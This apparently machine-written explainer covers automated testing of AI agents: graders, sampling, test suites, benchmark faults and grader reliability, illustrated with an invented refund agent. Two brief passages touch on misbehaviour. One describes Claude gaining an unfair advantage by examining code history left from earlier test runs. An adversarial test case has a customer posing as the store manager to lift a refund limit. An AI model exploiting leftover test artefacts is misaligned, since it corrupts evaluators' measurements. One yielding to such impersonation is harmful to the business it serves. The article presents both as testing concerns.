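# Automated testing of AI systems: what test suites cover, why their results can be reproduced, and what they miss

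## What an automated test of an AI system consists of

An automated test of an AI system supplies a prepared input, records how the system behaves, and applies a programmed check to decide whether the behaviour was correct. A test suite is a stored set of such tests, or a program that generates them. A team can run the whole suite overnight, or after every change to the system, because nobody has to read each answer. Ordinary software has been tested this way for decades. Systems built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, are harder to test this way. They answer in free text and can give a different answer each time they receive the same input.

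People still write the test cases and the rules for marking them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines automated evaluation in a way that excludes direct human judgement only from the scoring of individual test items. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It also tells evaluators to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

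Consider an invented example. An online shop runs a customer-support agent, that is, a language model that can take actions through software tools. This agent can look up an order, issue a refund, or transfer the conversation to a member of staff. Its written rules are short:

- The agent may refund up to $100 within 30 days of purchase.
- The agent must pass every other request to a person.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, outlines a similar test. A support agent has to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most 100 and send a confirmation.

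### From the input to the score

A test case begins with an input and a starting state. For the shop, the input might be a message from a customer asking for a refund on a broken kettle. The starting state is the shop's database, which shows that she ordered the kettle ten days ago for $40 and has not been refunded. The correct action depends on both. If she had bought the kettle 45 days ago, the agent should respond to the same message by transferring her to a person.

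The test runner is the software that feeds test cases to the system, collects the outputs and calls the grader. It has to restore the starting state before every run, meaning each execution of a test case. Otherwise, if the first run refunds an order, the second starts with that order already refunded and tests a different situation. Anthropic found a subtler form of this problem in its internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the code history left by earlier runs.

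Many conversations take several turns, and someone writing a list of customer messages in advance cannot anticipate what the agent will ask. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a second language model plays the customer. This model works from a goal and some hints, and sends one message at a time until the test is complete or the allowed number of turns runs out.

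The system under test is everything whose behaviour the test judges: the model, its instructions, its tools and the code around it. It leaves three kinds of evidence: its final reply, a record of its actions (also called a transcript, trace or trajectory), and the state of the world afterwards. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent tells the user the flight is booked, but the database may not contain a reservation. The refund agent could likewise promise $40 and pay nothing, and a check on the reply alone would miss it. Checking only the final state can also miss failures. If the agent pays the right amount without looking up the purchase date, the database will be correct only by luck. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue for this reason in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that testing should rest on the trajectory, since many failures are visible nowhere else.

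A grader then examines the evidence. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating graders automatically, lists the pieces as a task statement T, an initial state E₀, a trajectory τ and a final state E_f. The benchmark determines which of the last three the grader receives. Many graders are plain code. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system that generates test environments for agents, offers 15 types of check, including whether the agent called a particular action and whether a field in that call matched an exact value. In the kettle example, two such checks would confirm that the agent called the refund tool and that the amount was 40. Only one of the 15 types uses a second language model as the grader, and *ClawEnvKit* caps its share of a task's total weight at 55%, or 65% for tasks that depend on files.

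The grader returns a verdict, usually pass or fail, but both *Veritas* and *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* also allow for inconclusive runs. For example, if the simulated customer never gives an order number, the agent has no chance to apply the refund rule, and a "fail" would wrongly attribute a fault in the test to the agent.

The last part is the aggregate score. The simplest is the pass rate, the share of runs that the grader accepts. If the shop runs 20 cases ten times each and the grader accepts 188 of the 200 runs, the pass rate is 94%. It would be the same whether the 12 failures were clumsy transfers scattered over many cases or payments above the limit, a difference that would matter a good deal to the shop. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore suggests using averages for typical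 performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

### The model, the harness and the whole agent

When a run fails, the model may have misjudged the purchase date, or the code around it may have mishandled a correct decision. Testers can tell which happened by testing at three levels.

To test the bare model, testers send prompts straight to it and grade the replies. The shop could give the model a list of dates and amounts and ask whether the rules permit a refund in each case, without running any tools or moving any money.

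The harness is the code that turns the model into an agent: it supplies context, reads the output and runs the tools. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026), a study of how well developers test harnesses, singles out the code that depends on what the model returns, because this code has to interpret varied and unpredictable output correctly before the agent can act on it. Testers can check this code without running the model, although such a test does not cover the model's judgement. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) replace the model's replies with fixed ones, a technique that programmers call mocking. The fixed reply might request a refund of "forty dollars" where the refund tool expects the number 40. The harness should convert the amount or report an error, and it will do the same thing on every run if everything else is held fixed.

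The third level tests the whole agent, both model and harness, on a realistic case from start to finish. A tester can see only at this level whether the right customer gets the right refund. These tests are also the slowest, and their failures are the hardest to diagnose. Huo and colleagues point out that one wrong step early in a run can affect the steps that follow and become visible only at the end. To address this, Kohl and colleagues use the test automation pyramid, a long-used approach from software engineering with many quick tests of single components at the bottom and a few tests of the whole system at the top.

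Tests at different levels can give different results. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) separates out a guardrail layer, which enforces an organisation's constraints whatever the model produces. Suppose the shop's refund tool rejects any amount above $100. If the model tries to pay out $400, it fails its own test, but the agent as a whole loses no money. Together, these results show that the shop is safe for now, but only because of one line of code in the refund tool.

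### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

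Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "refunded", "issued" and "sent", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the temperature raises "refunded" to 87%, and doubling it to 2 lowers "refunded" to 51%. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so in practice the software takes the highest-scoring token every time.

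The small chance of a different token at each step adds up over a reply. If the most likely token has a probability of 95% at each of 40 steps, the chance of getting exactly those 40 tokens is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The model also computes each token from the text before it, so a different word near the start can change the rest of the reply. The agent's tool calls are made of tokens too, so sampling can change which action the agent takes and whether the customer gets her money.

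### Deciding what counts as correct

A test of ordinary software often ends in an equality check. For example, a test of a function that adds 2 and 3 passes only if the function returns 5. If the same kind of check were used on the refund agent's reply, and the expected text were "I have refunded $40 to your card", the reply "Your $40 is on its way back to you" would fail, though a customer would be content with either.

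Randomness and differences in wording both cause problems for an equality check, which compares the agent's reply with a sentence the tester wrote in advance. Even if the agent gave the same reply every time, the check would always fail if the reply's wording differed from the tester's. Making the output constant doesn't establish whether it is right.

Testers call whatever decides that question an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. A grader is an implemented oracle. Huo and colleagues write that correctness for a language-model agent is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a range of replies is acceptable. The check has to accept all of them and still catch real failures. An equality check still works where the right answer is a single value. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposal for a common format for agent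 tests, recommends code checks as the default for questions such as whether a file exists or a number is exact, and model graders for language and planning.

A strict grader can penalise a correct numerical answer for being rounded. When Anthropic first ran its model Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research, the model scored 42%. A researcher at the company found several faults in the test, including a grader that penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the team fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic does not break the gain down by cause, so the effect of the rounding fault alone is unknown.

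The shop's written rules serve as an oracle for part of the agent's behaviour. They determine whether a $40 refund on day ten is allowed, but not whether the reply was polite. They also leave some refund questions open. For example, a customer who asks for $80 today and another $80 tomorrow on the same order stays under the limit each time but collects $160. Anthropic proposes checking a test case by whether two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on it. Two managers at the shop might well disagree about the two $80 refunds, in which case the rule needs rewriting before any grader can apply it.

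### Deterministic runs and reproducible results

A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions. A result is reproducible if the original team or another team can use the recorded conditions to obtain it again, either exactly or within a stated statistical margin. In testing, either property can occur without the other, although people often treat the two words as synonyms.

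Suppose the shop's 200 runs produce 200 differently worded replies and a pass rate of 94%, and a second team repeats the test and gets 93%. If the stated margin was three percentage points, the result is reproducible even though the agent is not deterministic. But if a deterministic agent passes every case and nobody recorded which version of the instructions it had, another team could reproduce that result only by luck.

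Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw from a model's output, and the tests in *ClawEnvKit* use this setting "for reproducibility". However, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs still vary at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider's servers group requests into batches. Some leading models no longer offer the option. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature setting from a request unless the model's reasoning effort is "none", a level that GPT-6 Astra does not support. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. A team testing an agent built on either model has to accept varying outputs and aim for statistically reliable results. In 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*,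 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, said that consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

### Four kinds of suite

A team can use the same test setup for different purposes by changing the cases it runs. A functional suite checks that the system does what its requirements state. A boundary suite focuses on inputs at the edge of a rule, where a small change in the input should change the behaviour. A regression suite repeats stored cases after a change to the system, to check that what used to work still does. An adversarial suite uses inputs that try to make the system break a rule. Here is one case of each kind for the refund agent.

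| Suite | Input and starting state | The run passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A customer asks for a refund on a $40 kettle, ten days after purchase | the agent refunds $40 once, to that order |
| Boundary | A customer asks for a refund of $100.01, ten days after purchase | the agent pays nothing and transfers the request to a person |
| Regression | The shop has replaced the model; a customer asks for $60, 45 days after purchase, a case the old version passed | the agent still pays nothing and transfers the request |
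| Adversarial | A customer claims to be the store manager, declares the limit suspended and demands $400 | the agent pays nothing and transfers the request |

All four checks concern money and transfers, which code can verify in the shop's records without judging wording. The first two cases come from the written rules, the third from the agent's own history, and the fourth from someone's idea of how a dishonest customer might talk. An agent can easily pass the first three and fail the last, so Zhou treats adversarial behaviour as a separate risk that needs dedicated tests. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies to test their AI systems with incorrect or harmful inputs and to simulate edge cases, but only recommends adversarial testing.

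A pass/fail suite of this sort checks one system against its own requirements, and each failure points to something the team may have to fix before release. A benchmark compares many models on the same set of questions. NIST, for example, analysed data from 22 models on three benchmarks. A model can rank first on a benchmark and still give many wrong answers.

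## Functional tests against stated requirements

A functional test starts from a requirement, a sentence that states what the system should do. The tester picks a case the requirement applies to, finds something observable that would differ if the system violated it, and writes a check for that difference.

| Requirement | Case | Observable | Code check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may refund up to $100 within 30 days of purchase | A customer asks for a refund on a $40 kettle, ten days after purchase | The refund records | There is exactly one new refund, for this order, of 40.00 |
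| The agent must pass every other request to a person | A customer asks to change a delivery address | The transfer log and the order | There is one new transfer, no refund, and the same address as before |

The kettle case exposes a gap in the shop's rules. "May refund" only permits a refund, so an agent that transferred every customer to staff would break no written rule but would fail this test. The tester has assumed that the agent must refund every valid request. If the shop agrees, it should change "may" to "must". Otherwise, the check should also accept a transfer.

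Requirements also cover what a system should decline to do. In Zhou's example, an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software is asked for treatment advice. Even correct advice would be a failure, because it is outside the assistant's declared scope.

### Checks on the text of the reply

Because an equality check rejects any rewording of a correct reply, many testers search the reply for a required word or phrase instead. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, warn that an agent can pass such a search by listing every possible answer, and that the search can miss a "not". If the shop's check looks for "refunded", the reply "Your kettle cannot be refunded" passes. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, they found that faults in string matching overstated agents' performance by 5.2%. They also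 cite earlier work in which unstated assumptions about answer format understated performance by 5.3%.

A format check tests whether another program could read the output. JSON is a common text format that stores data in named fields, and a JSON schema specifies which fields must be present, what type each has and what values it may take. Suppose the agent has to report its decision as {"action": "refund", "order": "K1042", "amount": 40}. A schema can require that the action is either "refund" or "transfer" and that the amount is a number no greater than 100. It would reject an amount of "forty dollars", but it would accept a $40 refund on a kettle that the customer bought 45 days ago, because the message doesn't include the purchase date, which is in the shop's database.

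Code can also check whether a response follows instructions about its form, such as "answer in fewer than 50 words" or "do not use commas". IFEval, a suite that Google researchers published in 2023, consists of about 500 prompts with such instructions. Successors such as IFBench use the same method with other constraints. These suites need no human or model grader, and their results are easy to reproduce. But they cover only what a program can count or find, so the response "Your refund of $400 is on its way" would pass both example checks even if no refund had been issued.

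### Running generated code

When the output is a program, testers can run it. A unit test calls one piece of the program with known inputs and compares the result with the expected value. Suppose a model writes a function for the shop that takes an amount and a number of days and returns whether the agent may pay. One test checks that the function returns "yes" for $40 after ten days, and another checks that it returns "no" for $400 after 45 days. A function that ignores the number of days passes both, because the $400 request breaks the amount limit as well as the time limit. A third test, with $40 after 45 days, would catch the error.

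SWE-bench, published in 2023, uses unit tests to check how well models solve real software problems. Each problem comes from a resolved bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives the report or request and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and its solution must pass all of them. Some tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix and are included to catch damage to unrelated functions.

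Testers can also generate inputs automatically and compare the new program's results with those of a trusted one, a method called fuzz testing. This can miss errors if the inputs are too limited. Zhu and colleagues mention relu, a function that returns zero for every negative number. A program that always returned zero would pass a test that used only negative numbers. They also found that incomplete fuzz testing in KernelBench, a benchmark where models write code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

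### Tool calls and their arguments

The nearest equivalent of a unit test for an agent is a check on its tool calls and the values in them. Much of the evidence on such checks comes from τ-bench (tau-bench), a suite of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a retailer, and its later versions. According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), test cases in such suites can include a sequence of expected tool calls.

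A single wrong argument in a call can decide whether an agent passes a test case. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline task in which a customer wants to add a bag and pay with the gift card that has the smallest balance. The call needs a reservation code, a number of bags and a card number. The answer key, the stored record of expected actions, had the wrong card number, so an agent that followed the customer's instruction did not match it.

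Comparing whole sequences of calls is even stricter, and often too strict. Another airline task involved changing the flight, changing the passenger and adding bags. The answer key listed only one order for these changes, although the airline's policy allowed others. Cuadron and colleagues replaced it with three acceptable orders.

They also separated actions that change data, such as cancelling a booking, from actions that only read it. Across three models, each additional mismatch with the key in the number of data-changing actions cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%. Mismatches in reading actions had much smaller effects. This is partly because τ-bench grades by comparing databases, which only data-changing actions can alter. For the shop, the result still suggests that tests should check refund calls strictly but allow the agent to look up an order twice.

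### The final state of the database

A state check ignores how the agent got there and compares the database at the end of the run with the one that should exist. As *AppSci-Bench* (2026) explains, τ²-bench, the second version of the suite, computes the correct database by replaying the expected actions on a fresh copy of the starting data. The agent's database has to match it exactly. The agent must also have told the customer every fact that the case requires. The score is the product of the two conditions:

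R = R_db × R_comm

Each factor is either 1 or 0, so a run fails if it fails any one condition. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the database condition checks, for example, whether an order's status has changed to "refunded".

In the kettle case, the text check looks for the word "refunded", the call check looks for a refund call with the right order and amount, and the state check looks for exactly one refund of $40 in the database.

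| What the agent does | Text check | Call check | State check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies "I have refunded $40" without calling the refund tool | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Calls the tool correctly, gets an error, and replies "I have refunded $40" | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Pays $40 twice and replies "I have refunded $40" | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Pays $40 once and replies "Your money is on its way" | Fail | Pass | Pass |

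Only the state check gives the verdict that the customer and the shop would give in all four cases. It also works for longer tasks. *τ³-Bench*, Sierra's announcement of the third version of its test suite, describes banking tasks in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. A disputed payment might require it to freeze a card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit, and the grader checks the database for those changes. When the tasks came out in March 2026, the best model passed about 25% of them, and about 40% when it was given the right documents.

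Comparing the whole database also catches side effects, such as a correct refund followed by an accidental change of address. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate nine simulated apps, tests for unintended changes as well as completed tasks, according to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). But an exact comparison can fail a correct run over details that don't matter. If the shop's database stores the time of each transfer and a note in the agent's own words, no two correct runs will leave identical records. The tester has to exclude those fields or list their acceptable values.

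An agent can also reach the correct final state through a forbidden procedure. *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and healthcare, cites an example that *τ-bench* also acknowledged, in which an agent processes a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation. The database looks the same either way. *AppSci-Bench* has a model grade compliance with the airline's policy, but leaves that grade out of the score so that its results stay comparable with *τ²-bench*. The score is therefore not enough to show that an agent follows company policy.

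A test's starting data can also hide failures. In τ-bench, the agent can find a customer by name and postal code, and no two of the 500 customers in the retail data share both. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports that when testers added a second customer with the same name and postal code, two current models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, changed the wrong person's account. The lookup tool had returned only one record and given them no way to fetch the other. In a separate test where a second page of results was available, both models fetched it every time. The fault therefore lies largely in the tool, and no number of runs on the original data could have revealed it.

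### Requirements with more than one reading

A pass means that the agent did what the answer key requires. If a rule has two defensible readings and the key contains only one, an agent can follow the rule and still fail. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) searched the written policies of τ²-bench's airline and retail domains clause by clause for undefined terms, conflicting rules and situations the policies don't cover. Cao found 17 ambiguities, 15 of them in the airline policy, then examined 1,968 runs by three models and found that five of the ambiguities affected seven of the 50 airline tasks.

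One of them concerns compensation for delayed flights. The policy allows a voucher after the agent has confirmed the facts and changed or cancelled the booking. Agents usually took this to mean that a customer who keeps the booking gets nothing. The key for two tasks included the voucher anyway, and only one run in 24 passed. Cao considers both readings defensible. Cuadron and colleagues found the same rule in the original τ-bench, treated a key that included the voucher as a plain error, and removed it. The disagreement between two careful audits is some evidence that the policy is ambiguous.

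Another ambiguity comes from combining two clear rules. Passengers with the cheapest tickets may not change flights, but they may upgrade to a better cabin, and passengers in a better cabin may change flights. The policy doesn't specify whether a passenger may upgrade in order to change flights. τ³-bench revised both tasks that depend on this. According to Cao, one task now allows it and the other doesn't, and the revisions changed the tasks, not the policy. No single reading of the policy gives both answers, so an agent can pass both tasks only by following the hints in each.

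GPT-5 passed 32% of its runs on the seven affected tasks and 65% on the rest. The other two models' pass rates were only about five points lower on the affected tasks. Cao argues that these tasks can't simply be harder, because then GPT-5, the strongest model, should have had the smallest drop. The argument is plausible, but it rests on 28 runs per model and a single benchmark, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

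The retail policy had two ambiguities, but neither affected a score because the tools blocked the disputed actions. The refund shop's rules are unclear on whether two $80 refunds on one order are allowed. If the refund tool rejected any refund that brought an order's total refunds above $100, the agent would not have to interpret the rule, and testers could check the tool directly.

Language model developers also publish behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out how a model should treat users, whose instructions take priority and what it should refuse. A tester can derive cases from such a document as from the shop's rules, by choosing a clause and writing a prompt to which it applies. Many clauses use broad terms such as "helpful" or "harmful", so code alone can rarely grade the reply, and testers use model graders. When two clauses conflict, the tester has to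 decide which takes priority. A pass then shows that the model's reply matches the tester's decision, which may not be what the developer intended. The tester can apply Cao's remedies here too, by clarifying the clause or accepting more than one answer, and by reporting the results on ambiguous cases separately.

### When the tests are wrong

A faulty test can make a system look worse than it is by rejecting correct work, or better than it is by accepting wrong work, and τ-bench had both problems.

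One retail answer key required the agent to exchange an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbade. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such faults limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions lacked necessary detail. When they corrected the keys and filled in the instructions, GPT-5's airline score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%. Others also found problems with the airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* describes a cleaned version that keeps only 26 of the 50, and Cao counts 29 that τ³-bench revised.

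Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the opposite error with an agent that only returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct outcome for those tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes them. The shop's suite has a similar weakness. In three of the four example cases in the previous section, the expected result is a transfer to a person, so an agent that transferred every customer would score 75%.

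OpenAI found both errors in coding tests. In 2024 it made SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench problems, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems to remove unfair ones. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems from the selection that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited problems.

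In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem asked for a fix to pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, so that it would read type annotations. The tests tried to import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never named. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed before the tests had checked its solution. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One such problem came from a code change that had fixed three separate faults in a mathematical function. The tests covered all three faults, although the description mentioned only one.

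The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. It corresponds to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Because OpenAI picked problems that a model kept failing, the audit was well suited to finding correct solutions that the tests rejected, but not incorrect ones that they accepted. Zhu and colleagues cite a separate analysis of that second kind of error, which found that agents could pass 5.2% of the Verified problems without a correct solution.

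OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both reviews started from the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken tasks that the filter did not flag.

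This audit also found tests that accepted incomplete fixes because they barely exercised the requested feature. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Pass rates on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, a model passes about 587 tasks, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests could account for some of those passes. A model might also have guessed an unstated requirement, or its training data might have included the published solution.

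Zhu and colleagues recommend including an automatic solver to show that each task is possible. For the shop, that would be a short script that makes the correct refund or transfer in each case. If the script fails, the test is broken. The shop should also run an agent that does nothing and an agent that transfers everyone, and add more valid refund requests if either scores well. These controls won't find tests that are too strict. The original human fix for pyreverse passed every test in its problem because its author wrote the function that the tests import. To find such a fault, someone else has to solve the task using only the description, then run the tests on that solution.

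## Grading answers when no single output is correct

Code can check whether the refund agent paid the right amount, but the shop also cares what the agent tells the customer. When the agent transfers a request, its reply should make clear that a staff member will decide, and it should not promise any money. Many different replies would meet that requirement, and searching for particular words can't reliably identify them. Testers can ask another language model to grade the replies. They can also run the agent on several related inputs and check whether the outputs are consistent with each other, which doesn't require knowing the right answer to any of them.

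### How a model grader reaches a verdict

A model grader is a language model whose prompt contains the test case, the agent's output, a rubric and the verdicts it may return. A rubric is a list of criteria. The shop's rubric for transfers could be:

- The reply tells the customer that a member of staff will decide.
- The reply does not promise a refund.

Suppose a customer asks for $400 and the agent replies, "I've passed this to a colleague, and your $400 should be with you by Friday." The grader should pass the reply on the first criterion and fail it on the second. If it gave a single verdict for the whole reply, the shop would not know what to fix. The rubric also has to specify whether "should be with you" counts as a promise, and the simplest way to do that is to include an example in the prompt.

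The test runner can then fail to read the grader's verdict correctly. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) first extracted verdicts from the grader's free text, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro about 24% of them didn't match the expected format. Ayyagari then made the grader return its verdict in a fixed data format.

The shop's grader judges one reply at a time. In research, graders often compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie. A forced choice can suggest a difference that isn't there. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models grade two good answers to each of 29 tasks. When they scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap was 0.19 points for one grader and 0.36 for the other, and neither grader's scores favoured one set of answers by a statistically significant amount. The same graders still picked winners when they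 had to compare the answers.

### Checking the grader against people

To validate a grader, people label a sample of replies with the same rubric, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the tester compares the two sets of labels. The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading. If 95% of the shop's replies are sound, a grader that passes every reply agrees with people 95% of the time and catches nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

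κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and pₑ is the share that chance would produce, given how often each side uses each verdict. Perfect agreement gives 1. The grader that passes everything gets 0, because pₒ and pₑ are both 95%.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured 21 model graders from nine providers in about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared pairs of chatbot answers, the graders matched the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about a third, and correcting 85% for that gives a kappa of about 0.78. Their percentages also leave out comparisons that the experts called ties, while the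 kappas apparently include them.

On JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong, the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The shop therefore can't assume that a grader with a high public ranking will judge refund conversations well, so it needs labels on its own replies.

Repeating the test cannot replace human labels, because a grader that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Norman and colleagues presented each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased grader should pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, differed from that rate by 19 percentage points, yet its verdicts were the most repeatable in the study, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

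Earlier studies had found that graders favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no such effect, with a correlation of at most about 0.01 between the verdict and the difference in length. But they used only one prompt template and switched off the reasoning that some of the models normally do before answering.

### Different verdicts on the same answer

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 grade the same pairs of answers three times, using 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. The total scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts between any two runs. The total barely moved because the changes nearly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49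 towards the other. Outcomes changed most often when the comparison was close, with 43% changing where the grader had rated the two answers equal, compared with about 5% where it had a clear preference.

Verdicts vary more with some graders than with others. Ayyagari ran four graders ten times each on an older version of Arena-Hard, also at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Yorke's, because Yorke averaged two verdicts on a five-level scale, and a small shift in that average can turn a tie into a win. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the leading models were the same in all ten runs. With the Sonnet graders, the top three or top five differed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

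A team that only wants an overall pass rate can tolerate some inconsistency in verdicts. If it blocks a release because of one failed reply, it should grade that reply several times and take the majority verdict. Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. It took 11 repeats for a majority vote to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, so graders may need fewer repeats on clearer cases. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so some of the instability is position bias.

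Lowering the grading model's temperature, where possible, makes its scores more consistent. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grading model scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1.

The grader's instructions also affect its verdicts. When Yorke asked for the verdict alone, without reasoning, and dropped some related instructions, only 5.6% of outcomes changed between runs, but ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The new verdicts were more repeatable, though without human labels nobody can tell whether they were more accurate. In an earlier experiment, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the total score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes. If the shop changes its grader's model or prompt, it should treat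 the changed grader as a new test and validate it again.

### Correcting the failure rate for the grader's errors

Suppose the shop's grader flags 8% of replies as faulty. Some flags are false alarms, and some faulty replies escape. The shop can correct for both errors if it has measured two rates on human-labelled replies. Sensitivity is the share of faulty replies that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of sound replies that it leaves unflagged. The flags come from both groups:

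observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model graders. If the shop's grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. The same calculation in numbers of replies shows why the raw figure is more than twice as high:

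| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies | 318 | 35 | 353 |
| Sound replies | 482 | 9,165 | 9,647 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The grader wrongly flags only 5% of sound replies, but there are so many sound replies that they account for 60% of the flags.

The 3.5% is also uncertain, because the shop has only estimated the grader's error rates. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate θ as

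Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed rate among n graded replies, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ sound replies, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ faulty ones. If the shop grades 1,000 replies and measures the error rates on 100 sound and 100 faulty replies, the 95% margin is about 5.2 percentage points either way, so the true failure rate could be zero. Most of that margin comes from the uncertainty about specificity. With 1,000 labelled sound replies, it falls to about 2.5 points.

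For a single test, the shop would do better without the correction. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen replies and the shop counted the faulty ones, the margin would be about 2.6 points. Lee and colleagues tried seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, and for all seven, using the labels for direct human grading gave lower variance than the correction did. The correction is more useful when one set of labels is reused for many later test runs, but the grader's error rates then have to stay the same.

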